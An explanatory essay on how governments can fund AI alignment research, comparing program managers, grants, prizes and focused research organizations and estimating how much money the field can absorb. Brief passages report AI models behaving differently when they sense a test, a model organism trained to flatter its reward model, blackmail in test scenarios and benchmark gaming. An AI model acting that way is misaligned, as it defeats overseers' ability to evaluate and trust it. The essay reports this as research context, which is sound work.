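# How governments can fund AI alignment research: program managers, grants, prizes and focused research organizations

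## What alignment research is and why it is hard to fund

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. The UK government's July 2025 press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes it more simply as work "to make AI behave as designed". Much of this research happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and some happens in universities and non-profits. Governments now pay for part of it. The first round of one British fund gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to *The Alignment Project* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation started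 AI Forge in 2026, a program in which universities work on a list of problems that the government published.

A funder has to decide who picks the problems, who picks the people and when the money goes out. In an established science most of this is routine, because researchers broadly agree on which questions are open and what a good answer would look like. Alignment researchers agree on much less, so the funder has to look elsewhere for the judgment that researchers in the field would normally provide.

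### Three problems of different kinds

The theoretical problem is how to oversee a system that is more capable than its overseer. With an ordinary model, a reviewer can read the record of what it did, spot misbehavior, change the training and check again. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, points out in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this process depends on ground truth, meaning some independent way of knowing whether the behavior was good. If a system writes a million lines of code that no employee can follow, and the code has a subtle flaw, the reviewer has no ground truth and the process stops. Research on scalable oversight looks for procedures, often using AI systems to help check other AI systems, that let a weaker judge correctly evaluate the work of a stronger system. A theorist might ask under what assumptions such a procedure is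 guaranteed to work, and which of those assumptions a deceptive system could break. Much of this research depends more on mathematical reasoning than on computing power.

Finding out why a model misbehaves takes experiments. Some models behave differently when their input looks like a test, which makes test results hard to trust. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes one such case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His colleagues traced much of this "evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, to a single dataset. After they removed it, the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned.

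Researchers also deliberately train models to have known flaws, then test which methods find or remove them. Such a model is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In one experiment that Hubinger recounts, a team trained a model on invented documents about an AI that flatters its reward model (the program that scores a model's answers during training). The team then trained it to show some of the traits described in the documents, and the other traits appeared without further training, which nobody could have established by argument alone.

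Building verification tools is closer to engineering. For example, a company that wants an AI agent (a model that runs programs and sends messages by itself) to work on its files could use a sandbox, which is software that limits what the agent can access. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists as a research challenge a sandbox that is secure by construction, so that engineers can show in advance which actions and flows of information it rules out. Checking every action before it happens slows the agent too much, so DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring or sampling the rest. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pursues mathematical assurances about AI systems in its Safeguarded AI programme. This kind of work produces a tool that other people can run, and it probably takes a team of engineers who stay together for several years.

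### A field without a paradigm

Researchers often call alignment preparadigmatic, meaning that they do not yet agree on the central problems, the methods, or what counts as a solution. The word goes back to the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn's 1962 account of scientific change. A paradigm, in the narrower of his senses, is a piece of research so successful that a whole field takes it as a model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives researchers new puzzles, ways of attacking them, and the standard for judging proposed solutions. Before a field has one, rival schools use different procedures and theories, spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals, and make little progress together.

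The study of electricity was in this state in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters thought attraction was the basic phenomenon, others gave repulsion equal standing, and a third group thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Benjamin Franklin and his successors then worked out a theory that covered nearly all the known effects, and the schools faded. A funder in 1735 would have had trouble choosing among the schools. A panel of attraction theorists might well have turned down the fluid theorists, whose idea led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, and then to Franklin's theory.

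Alignment has some of the same symptoms, starting with inconsistent vocabulary. DARPA defines "AI control" as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, which is roughly what the British government means by "alignment". Hubinger uses "control" more narrowly, to mean making it as hard as possible for an already misaligned model to sabotage research. An official comparing two proposals on "control" could therefore be comparing work on different problems. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, describes a field without agreed concepts, theories or methods, but with rough agreement on which phenomena need explaining.

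Researchers in such a field rely on research taste, the ability to tell which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. People acquire it mostly by making choices and seeing how they turn out, and the feedback is slow. An experiment may produce a result within a day, but it can take years to learn whether the problem was a good choice. Taste developed in a neighboring field does not always carry over. Good judgment is therefore scarce in a young field, and outsiders have trouble recognizing it because researchers tend to become confident well before they become accurate. Insiders have trouble too, and Leike gives research taste as an example of something his team does not know how to evaluate reliably. When officials choose how to fund alignment research, they are therefore also choosing whose taste to trust.

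### The dispute over whether the description still fits

The case that alignment has grown up rests on measurement, and Leike makes it best. He lists several areas in which researchers can now put a number on progress. One number, for methods in which a weak supervisor trains a stronger model, is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on the weak supervisor's labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

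Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 90% after training on correct answers but 80% after training on the supervisor's flawed labels. Training on the flawed labels then recovers 20 of the 30 percentage points between 60% and 90%, so the PGR is two-thirds.

For models that the public uses, Anthropic relies on automated auditing, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the transcript. Leike reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and that fairly simple training changes reduced blackmail and similar behavior in test scenarios to about zero. He calls the measure very imperfect, and these are a developer's figures for its own models. The blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes models becoming more aligned on several measures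 as they become more capable, though it adds that the improvement has not kept up with the stakes.

Hubinger accepts most of that evidence and thinks it bears on the easy version of the problem. The misaligned behavior that researchers had met by November 2025 was easy to verify, he argues, because the models put the bad reasoning in plain words. His largest worry is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where a system does better if it gathers resources and influence. At the start of 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem by that route at 20–25%, and almost two years later he thought the field had barely encountered it. (He has moved on other routes. For the risk that the initial training on text produces a misaligned model by itself, he went from 5–10% down to 1–5%.)

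The formula for PGR illustrates the disagreement. Calculating its denominator requires the correct answers, so researchers can compute PGR only for questions with known solutions. They then have to hope that the method also works on questions without known solutions, which are the ones that make oversight a problem.

Leike doesn't dispute this. He calls the oversight of superhuman systems unsolved and reports little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer. He and Hubinger disagree about what people have to do about it. Leike wants to build an AI researcher that people can trust and that is as good as humans at alignment research, then have it take on the harder problem. Hubinger likes the plan but still wants people working on the hard parts, because the automated researcher itself has to be aligned, people who have never worked on a problem are badly placed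 to direct a machine that does, and time may run short at the end. A reader replying to Leike adds what seems a strong objection, that science catches errors because different groups make different ones, while a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

Other writers doubt that there is an agreed statement of the problem. One wrote the essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem* because they found the phrase widely used but unclear. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) go further in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, arguing that a "fully aligned end state" cannot be reached because nobody can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model. If they are right, a funder can still pay for safer systems but cannot define what would count as solving the problem.

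Both camps have a point about different parts of the field. Alignment has working methods and measures of progress for behavior that people can check, so calling that part preparadigmatic is out of date. Kuhn's description still fits work on behavior that people cannot check, because researchers have no agreed test of success for it. Official lists of problems also change quickly, but this is weak evidence that the field is unsettled, since DARPA planned to revise its list to keep up with a fast-changing technology. Its June 2026 list had three research areas, and a later version has four, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* on the website of GovSignals, the firm that runs the program's platform.

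### Why a government might pay

Economists call something a public good when one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published method for finding hidden faults in AI models comes close to this. The company that develops it pays the whole cost, but its rivals can use it for free and the public benefits from the lower risk. Companies will therefore tend to spend less on such work than it is worth to society.

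AI developers will still fund some alignment research, because customers notice when a model lies to them. Anthropic's work on blackmail and test awareness is the kind of repair a developer has its own reasons to pay for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also back the Alignment Project. The commercial motive is weaker for faults that have not appeared yet, for methods that help competitors just as much, and for findings that might delay a product. DARPA makes a similar argument about national security, where it says problems without an immediate commercial payoff stay "underfunded and under-explored". Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced" in the UK government's release. Both DARPA and AISI hand out research money, so their claims call for some caution, but the economic argument doesn't depend on them.

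A shortage of money does not prove that more money would help, but the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks it would. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he puts the existential risk from misalignment at 7% if governments coordinate and investment in safety is significant, and says that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". This is one person's estimate, and much of the case for public spending depends on whether something like it is true.

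Independent researchers also need access and computing power that an ordinary grant does not buy. Anthropic's staff needed the training data to find the dataset behind Opus 4.5's awareness of tests. A university group with access only to the public product could have noticed that awareness without ever finding its cause. Compute, the processing power for training and running models, is the other bottleneck, and the Alignment Project offers cloud credits for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". In DARPA's news release *AI Forge* (2026), Matthew Marge, who manages the program of that name, says that companies have the models and the compute, universities have deep research and train the next generation, and some work needs both. A government can bargain for access on behalf of many small groups that could not get it alone. As long as developers do most of the measuring, the public mostly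 has to trust what they report about how aligned the models are.

### The options

A government has six main ways to turn a budget into research, and it can combine them.

- Program manager: an expert on a fixed term designs a research program, picks its teams and can redirect or end their work. People call this the ARPA model, after the American agency now named DARPA, and ARIA uses it for Safeguarded AI.
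- Government-set problem list: officials, usually with outside advice, publish the problems and invite teams to propose work on them. In AI Forge a Governing Council picks university teams for 12-month awards, with a cap of $1.5 million in the first cycle, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.
- Open grants: researchers propose their own projects, and the funder chooses among them, usually with expert reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute gave between £50,000 and £1 million per project this way through the Alignment Project.
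- Prize: the funder announces a goal or a contest in advance and pays only whoever meets the goal or places best. The competitors carry the cost of failure, so the funder has to be able to say beforehand what success is.
- Focused research organization (FRO): a non-profit with a full-time team and a fixed life builds one defined tool, dataset or method. It suits work that is too large for a university group and has no obvious buyer.
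- In-house team: the government employs the researchers itself. AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, who get priority access to leading models.

| Option | Who picks the problem | Who picks the people | When the money goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program manager | The manager | The manager | In stages, as long as the manager continues the work |
| Government-set list | Officials and their advisers | A selection panel or council | Over a fixed award |
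| Open grants | The researchers, within a broad call | The funder, usually on reviewers' advice | Over the life of the grant |
| Prize | The prize's designers | Nobody in advance; competitors select themselves | After the result |
| FRO | The founders and the funder together | The funder picks the founders, who hire the team | Over several years, toward one product |
| In-house team | Research leaders inside government | The same leaders, through hiring | Continuously, as salaries and compute |

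## Working out what kind of funding a research problem needs

An official who starts with a favorite mechanism will tend to see every problem as a fit for it, so it is better to start with the problem. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, compared historical and modern ways of paying for research and concluded that no mechanism is best in general. The right choice depends on what the funder knows and where the good ideas come from. Four questions cover most of this:

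1. Can the funder state the goal?
2. Can the funder recognize success cheaply, in a way that researchers cannot game?
3. Who knows best which approach is promising?
4. Does the work need a coordinated full-time team?

The official should ask them about each problem separately, because two problems in alignment can need quite different funding.

### Stating the goal

A prize lets a government set a goal without deciding how to reach it or who is best placed to do so, an advantage Thomas Kalil describes in the Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation*. In 1795 the French government offered a prize for a way to preserve food for its army and navy, although nobody then understood why food spoils. Nicolas Appert won it in 1810 by heating food packed in bottles.

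*Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) sorts funding mechanisms by how much the funder knows. When the funder shares the financial risk, the paper suggests research grants if the funder has no specific objective, a prize if the funder knows the objective but not the solution, and a procurement contract if the funder knows both. A prize also needs what Kalil calls "victory conditions", so that competitors know what they have to do and have fewer grounds to sue afterwards. For example, "make AI systems honest" is too vague to be a victory condition, but "find the flaw that we trained into this model" might be clear enough.

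A funder who can't state the goal can ask for ideas first. The US Air Force did this in 1981, when it began the work that led to the F-22 fighter. The replies ranged from an ultralight aircraft to a 120,000-pound "battle cruiser", and the Air Force wrote detailed specifications from the best ideas. It put off prototypes until 1986 because building them earlier would have meant fewer participants and fewer ideas. An alignment funder can't wait five years, but it could pay for short papers and small exploratory projects before it settles on a program.

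Sometimes nobody notices a need until a researcher has the idea. Maurer and Scotchmer call such ideas scarce, and a funder cannot specify them in advance. A preparadigmatic field probably has many of them, which is a good reason to reserve some money for proposals that fit no official list.

### Recognizing success

RSA, a company that sold encryption software, once offered a prize for finding the factors of a 2048-bit number. The factors are extremely hard to find, but anyone can check an answer with one multiplication, and nobody can fake one. Alignment has few checks like this. If a funder pays for a high score on a test of honesty, a team can train a model to do well on it without making the model more honest elsewhere. This can also happen without the team intending it, if the model can tell when it is being tested.

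Funders could also judge work by how many people adopt it. In Lyon's silk industry, a committee rewarded inventors partly according to how many weavers took up their improvements. Wide use is harder to fake than a good demonstration, so this check suits tools, but it is a poor test of theory about systems that do not exist yet.

Grants can work even when the funder pays in advance, can't enforce the researcher's promise and can't easily check the work. Maurer and Scotchmer explain this by the prospect of future grants, which researchers risk losing if they don't do the work. Suppose a researcher gets £200,000 for work that costs £150,000, has a fundable idea every two years on average, and discounts the future at 10% a year. Future grants are then worth £250,000 to the researcher (0.5 × £50,000 ÷ 0.1), which is more than the £150,000 they would save by taking the money and doing nothing,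 so they do the work. With one idea every five years, future grants are worth only £100,000, and the researcher gains more by doing nothing. The threat of losing future grants therefore also tends to keep researchers who have ideas more often in the system.

A government that runs one round of alignment grants and promises no more loses most of its ability to motivate researchers with the prospect of future funding. Maurer and Scotchmer acknowledge that honest researchers can fail too, so the funder has to look at their record over time. Somebody on the funder's side must understand the work well enough to tell a good attempt that failed from no attempt.

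### Who knows which approach is promising

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts, and much of the later economics builds on his comparison. In his model, the competing researchers all have the same idea and only the sponsor is uninformed. A prize makes use of what the researchers know, because they enter only if they expect to cover their costs. With contracts, the sponsor decides how many teams work on the problem and can avoid needless duplication, but it has worse information than the researchers.

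Suppose a solution is worth £10 million to the public, each attempt costs £1 million, and each attempt independently has an 80% chance of failing. The best number of attempts is four, since the fourth adds £1.02 million of expected benefit and the fifth adds only £0.82 million. A £10 million prize would draw about eight teams, because each team considers its own chance of winning but not how its entry lowers everyone else's. A sponsor who knows these figures should therefore sign contracts with four teams rather than offer the prize.

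Now suppose the chance of failure is 98% and only the researchers know it. Nobody enters for the prize, so the government keeps its money. If it had signed four contracts instead, it would have spent £4 million for an expected benefit of about £0.8 million. Prizes therefore do better than contracts when researchers know much more than the funder about what will work, and contracts do better when the funder knows enough to choose the number of teams and duplicated work is expensive.

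A prize selects teams that think they can win. This helps less in alignment than in most fields, because the field is young and researchers may not know whether they can. Maurer and Scotchmer also object that models like Wright's leave out the scarcity of ideas. If only one person has thought of the right approach, the funder's main problem is to find that person.

When nobody knows which approach will work, the funder should support several and move money as the evidence comes in. If five approaches each have a 20% chance of success and fail for unrelated reasons, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as low as 20%.

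Nuclear fusion is a mixed precedent for public funding. Researchers understood almost all of the twenty or so approaches to it by 1952. In the 1960s a Soviet design, the tokamak, did well in trials, and funders around the world moved money to it. Maurer and Scotchmer count this in favor of public funding, since private rivals might have hidden such results. But when they wrote in 2003, none of the approaches had reached its goals or been ruled out by experiment, so funders may have moved too much money to the tokamak.

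A program manager can make such changes partway through because the same person designs the research and controls the money. The former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar sees this as a large part of why the ARPA model works, according to *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022), a paper from the Washington think tank IFP.

### What better taste is worth

A simple formula shows how much depends on the selector's taste. Suppose the true values of proposals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a selector scores every proposal and funds the highest. Let r be the correlation between the scores and the true values. A proposal that scores one standard deviation above average is then worth, on average, r × σ more than a typical proposal. Let i, the selection intensity, be how far above average the funded proposals score, in standard deviations. Then:

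expected gain per funded proposal over random choice = i × r × σ

The selection intensity, i, depends only on the share of proposals that are funded. The Alignment Project's first round funded roughly 60 of 800 proposals, which gives an i of about 1.89.

| Selector's accuracy (r) | Expected gain over a lottery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.38σ |
| 0.5 | 0.94σ |
| 1 | 1.89σ |

These values of r are illustrative. Nobody knows the real figure for alignment. (A funder can measure how often reviewers agree, but they can agree and all be wrong.)

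Attracting more applications helps only a little. Doubling the proposals from 800 to 1,600 for the same 60 places raises i only to 2.18, so a selector with an r of 0.2 gains 0.44σ instead of 0.38σ. With the original 800 proposals, a selector with an r of 0.3 gains 0.57σ.

A funder can also average the scores of several selectors. If each of k selectors has accuracy r, and any two of them have scores that correlate at c, the accuracy of the average is:

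r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

If five selectors each have an r of 0.2 and their errors are unrelated, c is only 0.04, their average has an accuracy of 0.42, and the gain doubles to 0.78σ. If they share the same training and its blind spots, c might be 0.5, which would reduce the accuracy to 0.26 and the gain to 0.49σ. Even an unlimited number of such selectors could not raise the gain above 0.53σ. A panel of attraction theorists in 1735 would have had this problem whatever its size. In alignment, adding a competent reviewer from a rival school probably helps more than adding another from the same one.

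The normal distribution may be the weakest assumption here. Research values could be heavy-tailed, with a few projects accounting for much of the total value. Suppose that 8 of the 800 proposals are worth 100 units each and the other 792 are worth 1. A lottery for 60 places picks 0.6 of the valuable ones on average and yields about 119 units. A careful panel that rejects anything strange, including all eight, gets 60 units, less than the lottery. A panel that finds just two of the eight gets 258. In such a field, the average accuracy of a selector's scores is a poor guide to the value of the proposals they pick. The funder needs people who sometimes recognize an exceptional proposal, and rules that let them fund it when their colleagues disagree.

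### Needing a full-time team

University groups do well on questions that one or two people can answer and publish. They are less suited to software that others will rely on, because students leave and maintaining software doesn't earn them a doctorate. If the work splits into independent pieces, grants or prizes can pay for it. If different groups can build the pieces but the pieces have to fit together, the funder needs a program manager to coordinate them. If the same people have to work on the whole thing for years, the funder needs a focused research organization or an in-house team.

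Prizes are weak here because competitors must pay for the work before they can win. Twenty people at £150,000 a year each cost £9 million over three years, and few groups can raise that on the chance of winning. A funder can instead use a small contest to find a team and then give that team a larger contract. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020) reach a similar result in theory in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*. When a funder wants both a new idea and an efficient way to carry it out, the best mechanism in their model relies mainly on a follow-on contract, with a cash prize as a supplement.

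Together the answers point to a mechanism:

| Can the funder state the goal? | Is there a cheap, reliable check? | Who knows the best approach? | Is a full-time team needed? | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, precisely | Yes | Unknown people outside government | No | Prize |
| Only broadly | No | Individual researchers | No | Open grants |
| Yes, as a set of problems | Partly | Officials know the problems, researchers the methods | No | Government-set list |
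| Yes, for the program as a whole | Only for an expert who follows the work | Nobody yet, but one person can compare approaches | Several teams that need coordination | Program manager |
| Yes, as one product | Yes, through testing and use | The founders | Yes, for a fixed period | FRO |
| It changes with the government's needs | Partly, with confidential access | Government staff | Yes, with no end date | In-house team |

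Problems will often fall between two rows. The second question should then usually count most, because a funder can recover more easily from choosing the wrong team than from paying for the wrong result.

### When the ARPA model fits

The case for a program manager also depends on the state of the field. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, argues that the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on a technology near the start of its S-curve, in an inefficient innovation system. An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, and slows again as the technology matures.

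Alignment clearly meets the inefficiency condition, since developers underinvest in it and outside researchers lack access. It partly meets the mission condition. Its broad purpose is clear, and a manager can set a concrete goal for one program without waiting for the field to agree, but that goal may turn out to be wrong.

The S-curve condition is harder to apply. Researchers can plot progress for behavior that people can check, but they have no agreed way to measure progress in overseeing more capable systems. Slow progress there could mean that an approach is at the start of its curve or that it will never work, and a manager would have trouble telling which.

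The model also needs a good manager. Under the selection formula, one manager with an r of 0.5 beats the panel of five with unrelated errors (0.94σ against 0.78σ), but one with an r of 0.2 does much worse than the panel. A single manager's mistakes tend to lean the same way across the whole program. A government that isn't sure it can tell which managers have good taste would do better to appoint two or three with different views and give each a smaller budget.

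### Three alignment problems

In the theory of how a weaker judge can oversee a stronger system, for example, a funder can state the goal only broadly. Other mathematicians can check a proof, but they can't easily check whether its assumptions will hold for a future model. The useful ideas are scattered among researchers, and most of the work takes one or two people. These conditions suggest open grants, with selectors from different schools of thought and enough future rounds to give researchers a reason to build a good record. A prize for a proof becomes reasonable once someone has turned part of the problem into an exact conjecture.

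Experiments on why models misbehave have clearer goals, such as finding the cause of a model's awareness of tests. Researchers can check an answer fairly well by removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the behavior goes away, though the fix might only make the behavior harder to see. The people who know best which approach to try are often those with access to the training data. A small team can usually do the work if it has that access and enough compute. A government list or a program manager fits well if the government negotiates access for the teams. An in-house team makes sense where developers will share data only with officials. A contest could also work for flaws that researchers plant on purpose, since the organizers already know the answer.

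A funder of a secure sandbox for AI agents can specify which actions and information flows the software must prevent. Outsiders can try to break the sandbox, and engineers can prove that it meets its specification, although the specification may leave out something important. Nobody yet knows which design is best, and building it needs a lasting team. That suggests starting with a program manager who funds several designs in parallel, then setting up a focused research organization to build the one that best withstands testing.

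## Deciding how much money the field can use

Whatever the funding mechanism, the size of the budget should depend on absorptive capacity, the amount of new money a field can turn into useful research in a given time. A government can double a budget in a year, but training people who can supervise alignment research takes much longer. If funding grows much faster than the number of supervisors, much of the extra money will probably go to higher pay or weaker projects.

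### The size of the field

Nobody has a good census of alignment researchers. A count from September 2025 found 68 active organizations doing technical AI safety work, with about 620 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. Its author searched for organizations, looked at their websites and estimated the staff of each. The figure is too high for alignment alone, because technical AI safety also covers security and tests for misuse, and the list includes one organization twice. But it also leaves out many academics and Chinese groups, and a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the center's entry should be about 18 instead of 10. It seems safe to say that the field has hundreds of full-time technical researchers, but a more precise number would be uncertain.

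The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main private funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The rows add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports $351 million for 2025 in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), somewhat less than the bulletin's $400 million. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. These totals include things like training programs, so the amount for alignment research is smaller, and nobody seems to have calculated it.

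Private funding may therefore triple in a year, in a field whose headcount had been growing by about 21% a year. A government that starts funding alignment will be looking for the same people as other funders, so it should ask those funders about their plans before setting its budget.

### Where the money gets stuck

The supply of senior researchers is probably the tightest limit on how much money the field can use. By one estimate, training fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, several times the number in the 2025 count, and most of them will need someone experienced to tell them when a result is wrong or unimportant. When funding grows faster than the number of supervisors, the same few people are listed as advisers on many proposals, and groups add junior researchers under a leader who no longer has time to read their work.

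A shortage of well-posed problems is harder to notice because the number of proposals can keep rising, even as more of them repeat each other or relabel existing work as alignment. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that funders usually expect an applicant to diagnose the field, design a project and nominate themselves to run it. It suggests giving the diagnosis and design to specialists, so that grant-makers only have to judge whether a person can carry out a plan. That would save a lot of time, but in a field that hasn't yet agreed on its basic questions and methods, it also means relying heavily on the specialists' taste.

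Compute is the easiest limit to see and fix. Teams wait for processors or shrink their experiments, and more money usually solves the shortage. But a bigger grant may not buy access to the best models. Teams without that access will still publish papers about small open models, so a funder may only discover the problem by checking which models the papers used.

Grant-makers' time also limits how much money the field can use. On the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving has 70 staff for about $1 billion, or $14 million each, and the OpenAI Foundation has two for an expected $250 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to give out because there are too few grant-makers. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and is hiring grant-makers, so neither is impartial. Still, a Coefficient Giving recruitment appeal, *AI safety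 is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says the organization had to extend its application deadline because too few people applied. Overstretched grant-makers take longer to decide, make larger grants and go back to people they already know.

### What happened in other sciences

Most research spending is salaries, and the supply of trained scientists responds slowly to pay. Using US survey data on wages, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defense such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a press account of the study, mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defense, got no such raises, which makes it more likely that the spending was the cause. Goolsbee concluded that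 the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Companies without government money also had to pay their scientists more, so some of the public research came at the expense of private research.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose one funder pays for a whole field and spends everything on salaries, and let ε be the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. Then:

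number of researchers ∝ budget^(ε ÷ (1 + ε))

Doubling the budget hires 26% more researchers at 59% higher pay if the elasticity of researcher supply with respect to pay (ε) is 0.5, or 59% more researchers at 26% higher pay if ε is 2.

A government funds a small share of alignment research, and AI developers largely set the pay. Its grants are unlikely to raise salaries across the field, but they have to compete with what developers offer. If a government hires someone away from a developer's alignment team, the public may get more independent work, but the field does not gain a researcher. When estimating how many researchers the funding would add, an official should count only people who would otherwise work on something other than alignment.

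The doubling of the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is a warning about speed. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, describe how it went from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a rise of 76% after inflation. Growth then dropped to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007, so the budget shrank in real terms. Researchers had applied for more grants during the boom, and they applied for even more when money got tight. The effect shows in the NIH's main grants for individual laboratories:

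| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

By 2006 the NIH was making fewer of these grants than before the doubling began. The number of postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) had risen quickly while the number of lead researchers barely changed, so many who trained during the boom had no lead position to move into. Freeman and Van Reenen also found it hard to show that the doubling raised scientific output. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it, and that counting papers doesn't measure their quality.

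Their explanation starts from simple bookkeeping. If K is the number of researchers, I the number who join each year and δ the share who leave, then:

K this year = I + (1 − δ) × K last year

Suppose a field has 600 researchers, 10% leave each year, and a government wants 1,200. To get there in one year, the field must recruit 660 people, and afterwards it needs only 120 a year. Over five years, annual recruitment would rise from 180 to 228 before settling at 120, and far fewer people would train for jobs that then disappear. Freeman and Van Reenen say that setting up five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. They recommend growing smoothly toward a level the government can sustain, with "bridge funding" to support laboratories through sudden changes.

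A government can also try to draw in established scientists from other fields. To study how much money this takes, Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH competitions that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic. He measured how close each competition was to scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied. His summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented?* (2019), estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million in return for a 30% change in their research, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

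Researchers' decisions to apply depended far more on how close the topic was to their earlier work than on the size of the prize money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on that decision as being at the 80th percentile. Myers also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but lost because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work was closer to the topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

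The costs don't settle whether targeted funding is worthwhile. An early version of the paper, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about the same. The published version is more favorable to targeted funding, because targeted competitions may attract more productive scientists, enough to more than cover the extra cost. Biomedical researchers also have laboratories and equipment to convert, so a mathematician can probably change topic for less money. For alignment, it makes sense to recruit from nearby fields. A complexity theorist who already studies how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover needs a much smaller incentive to work on scalable oversight than a roboticist does.

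### Spending £120 million

The Alignment Project's first round spent £27 million on 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. At that rate, another £120 million for open grants would pay for about 267 more. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the round had a shortlist of 101. Funding the 41 shortlisted projects that did not get a grant would use about £18 million. The other 226 projects would have to come from the roughly 700 applications that missed the shortlist, or from people who did not apply.

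The selection formula gives a rough estimate of the loss in quality. The selection intensity is 1.89 for the best 60 proposals and about 0.74 for the next 267. If the selectors' accuracy is 0.5, the expected gain over a random proposal falls from 0.94σ to 0.37σ. If their accuracy is 0.2, it falls from 0.38σ to 0.15σ. So the less an official trusts the selectors, the less quality they can expect to lose by funding proposals further down the list. But the formula only compares proposals with each other. If a typical proposal isn't worth £450,000, a slightly better one may not be either.

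Finding enough people is the bigger problem. Even with one full-time researcher each, 267 projects would need as many people as 43% of the 2025 count. Many could come from mathematics or economics, as some did in the first round, but someone would have to teach them what matters in alignment. Larger grants would help the reviewers more than the field. The same money could pay for 30 teams at £4 million each, but that would require 30 available people who could each lead a team.

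### Whether AI agents can do the work instead

If AI agents could do alignment research, a funder could buy research by buying compute, and the shortage of people would matter less. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), whose experiments were mostly on small open models. The paper covers ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one processor, got a score on three to five benchmarks, and tried again.

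On all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same benchmarks. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

That comparison favors the agents, because only they could learn from each result and their score is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the safety score without damaging the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues, two of whom have Anthropic affiliations, acknowledge the first two points and do not call it a direct comparison.

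An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding processors, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests that research taste matters much less when a benchmark can score every attempt.

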